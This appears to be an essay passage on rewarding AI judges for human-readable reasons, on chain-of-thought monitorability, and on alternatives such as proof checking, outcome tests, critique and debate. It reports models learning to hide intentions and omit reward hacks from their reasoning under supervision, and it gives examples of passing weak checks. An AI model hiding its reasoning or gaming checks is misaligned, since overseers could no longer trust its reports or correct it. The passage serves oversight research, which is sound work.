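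### Sound reasons that annotators never wrote

Training a capable judge model to match its annotators' reasons can penalize it for detecting things they missed. Suppose experts compare 1,000 pairs of programs. In 50 pairs, they choose a program with a security flaw that they overlooked. In another 100, they choose the better program but miss the most important reason it is better.

A judge that finds every flaw but reports only the most important one disagrees with the experts' choice in the first 50 pairs. Outcome-only training would reward it on the other 950, while a method that also requires matching reasons, such as R-Align, would reward it on only 850. A judge that misses the same flaws as the experts could earn the full reward on all 1,000. Rewarding reasons therefore increases the penalty for being better than the annotators, at least when the method treats the reference list as complete.

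Experts can often recognise a good reason that they would not have thought of. If a judge points to the line with the security flaw, an expert who missed it may be able to confirm it in a minute. The experts who rated a proof checker's criticisms for *DeepSeekMath-V2* did this kind of work. Ought's proposal to break long tasks into short ones also relies on the hope that people can follow each part even if they could not have produced the whole.

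Oversight that relies on human reasons works only while somebody can follow the explanation. Some good judgments may depend on thousands of weak signals that don't reduce to a few readable steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that in image recognition and language processing, networks trained end to end replaced more structured systems and did much better. They expect developers to face strong pressure to train for results in other areas too. If the readable system is clearly worse, a company with competitors may not want to keep it.

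### Better statements without better judgment

A model rewarded for giving good reasons can earn the reward by changing only what it writes. OpenAI found in 2025 that when developers apply strong supervision directly to models' visible reasoning, the models can learn to hide their intentions and continue to misbehave.

Google reported a similar effect in its safety document for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The document describes a small experimental run with training pressure on the model's reasoning. The share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) that the model left out of its reasoning more than tripled during the run. In a comparable run without the pressure, the share stayed about the same.

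Models may also write down less of their reasoning as they improve, which would leave people less to judge. Early in 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. By November, it expected monitoring to become harder as models scale, partly because models with better pretraining can solve more problems without writing out steps (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers had already noticed less visible reasoning in OpenAI's Astra.

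One response is to train models for a closer link between reasoning and output. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict, without using any monitor's assessment of the reasoning. They say this recovered most or all of what earlier training had damaged. But in one of their settings, a model that had learned to shorten its reasoning recovered less than a quarter of what it had lost on hard mathematics problems.

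Predictability is a limited test of a judge's reasons, because a judge that chooses by length and then writes a reason to fit is also easy to predict. But Anwar and colleagues find that their gains come with more faithful reasoning, so the method may help in practice even though the reward doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) has a more encouraging result about explanations themselves. Researchers trained a model to explain its behaviour on multiple-choice questions with hints, while also teaching it new behaviour on gibberish text with no explanations. The model then explained the new behaviour accurately as well, so it had apparently learned something about describing its own behaviour, and not only a set of suitable phrases.

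Developers can also avoid putting pressure on the reasoning they want to monitor. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect whether reasoning stays informative. Training models on documents and example answers, as Li's team did, is one way to avoid that pressure. On both Qwen models, this worked better than training on example reasoning without the documents.

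### Alternatives to human reasons

For some tasks, developers can avoid the problem by checking the work in another way. The table compares four methods.

| Method | What people still have to supply | Where nobody needs to write reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | An exact statement of what to prove | Theorems and precisely defined properties of software |
| Outcome checks | Correct answers, tests or rules | Mathematics with known answers, well-tested code, games |
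| Critique by other models | A decision on whether each fault is real | Work whose faults are easy to confirm once found |
| Debate between models | A verdict on the disputed point | Questions that come down to a point people can check |

Machine-checked proof gives the strongest guarantee. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it doesn't matter how the model found the proof or whether a person would have thought of it. People still have to state the right theorem. If they ask only for a proof that a sorting program returns a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. They also need to require that the output contains the same items as the input.

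Outcome checks cover more tasks but are easier to cheat. Yang and colleagues describe how developers compare mathematical answers with known solutions and run tests on code, which lets them score huge numbers of attempts without a person reading each one. This is enough when only the result matters and the check measures it well. But a program can pass its developer's tests and fail on other inputs, so it helps to add hidden tests. An outcome check also gives little evidence of whether an answer came from sound reasoning, which matters if the same model will later work on problems without a check.

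Creative writing, open-ended questions and long sequences of actions often have several good outcomes and no exact test, so developers use other models as judges or critics. A critic can save people the work of finding a fault, for example by pointing to a sentence that contradicts the source it cites. But a person or another model still has to decide which faults are real and which are important. If a model decides, its biases matter as much as those of any reward model. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more open to shared errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

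Debate is meant to reduce how much a human has to judge. Two models argue for opposite answers, and each attacks the weakest part of the other's case until they reach a point that a judge can settle. In a dispute over a long financial report, the judge might only have to check one figure. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute divides the safety argument for methods such as debate into smaller claims that researchers can test by proof or experiment. Debate removes the need for people to write reasons in advance, but they still have to tell good reasons from merely persuasive ones. Models used as judges are often poor at this, and a plausible explanation made many of them more willing to accept a wrong answer.

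None of the four methods fits Ought's example of forecasting a vaccine's effects over decades. The question has no formal statement, the outcome comes too late, and critics or debaters may disagree about something that nobody can yet check. For such questions, people have to judge the reasoning itself, and it will be hard to tell whether a model trained on their judgments has learned to reason well. Developers could test this kind of training on forecasts that resolve within a few months. They would train one model on people's judgments of the reasoning and another on people's overall ratings of the forecasts, then use the real outcomes only to compare the two models. The forecasts would have to be about events after the models' training data ends, or a model might remember what happened.
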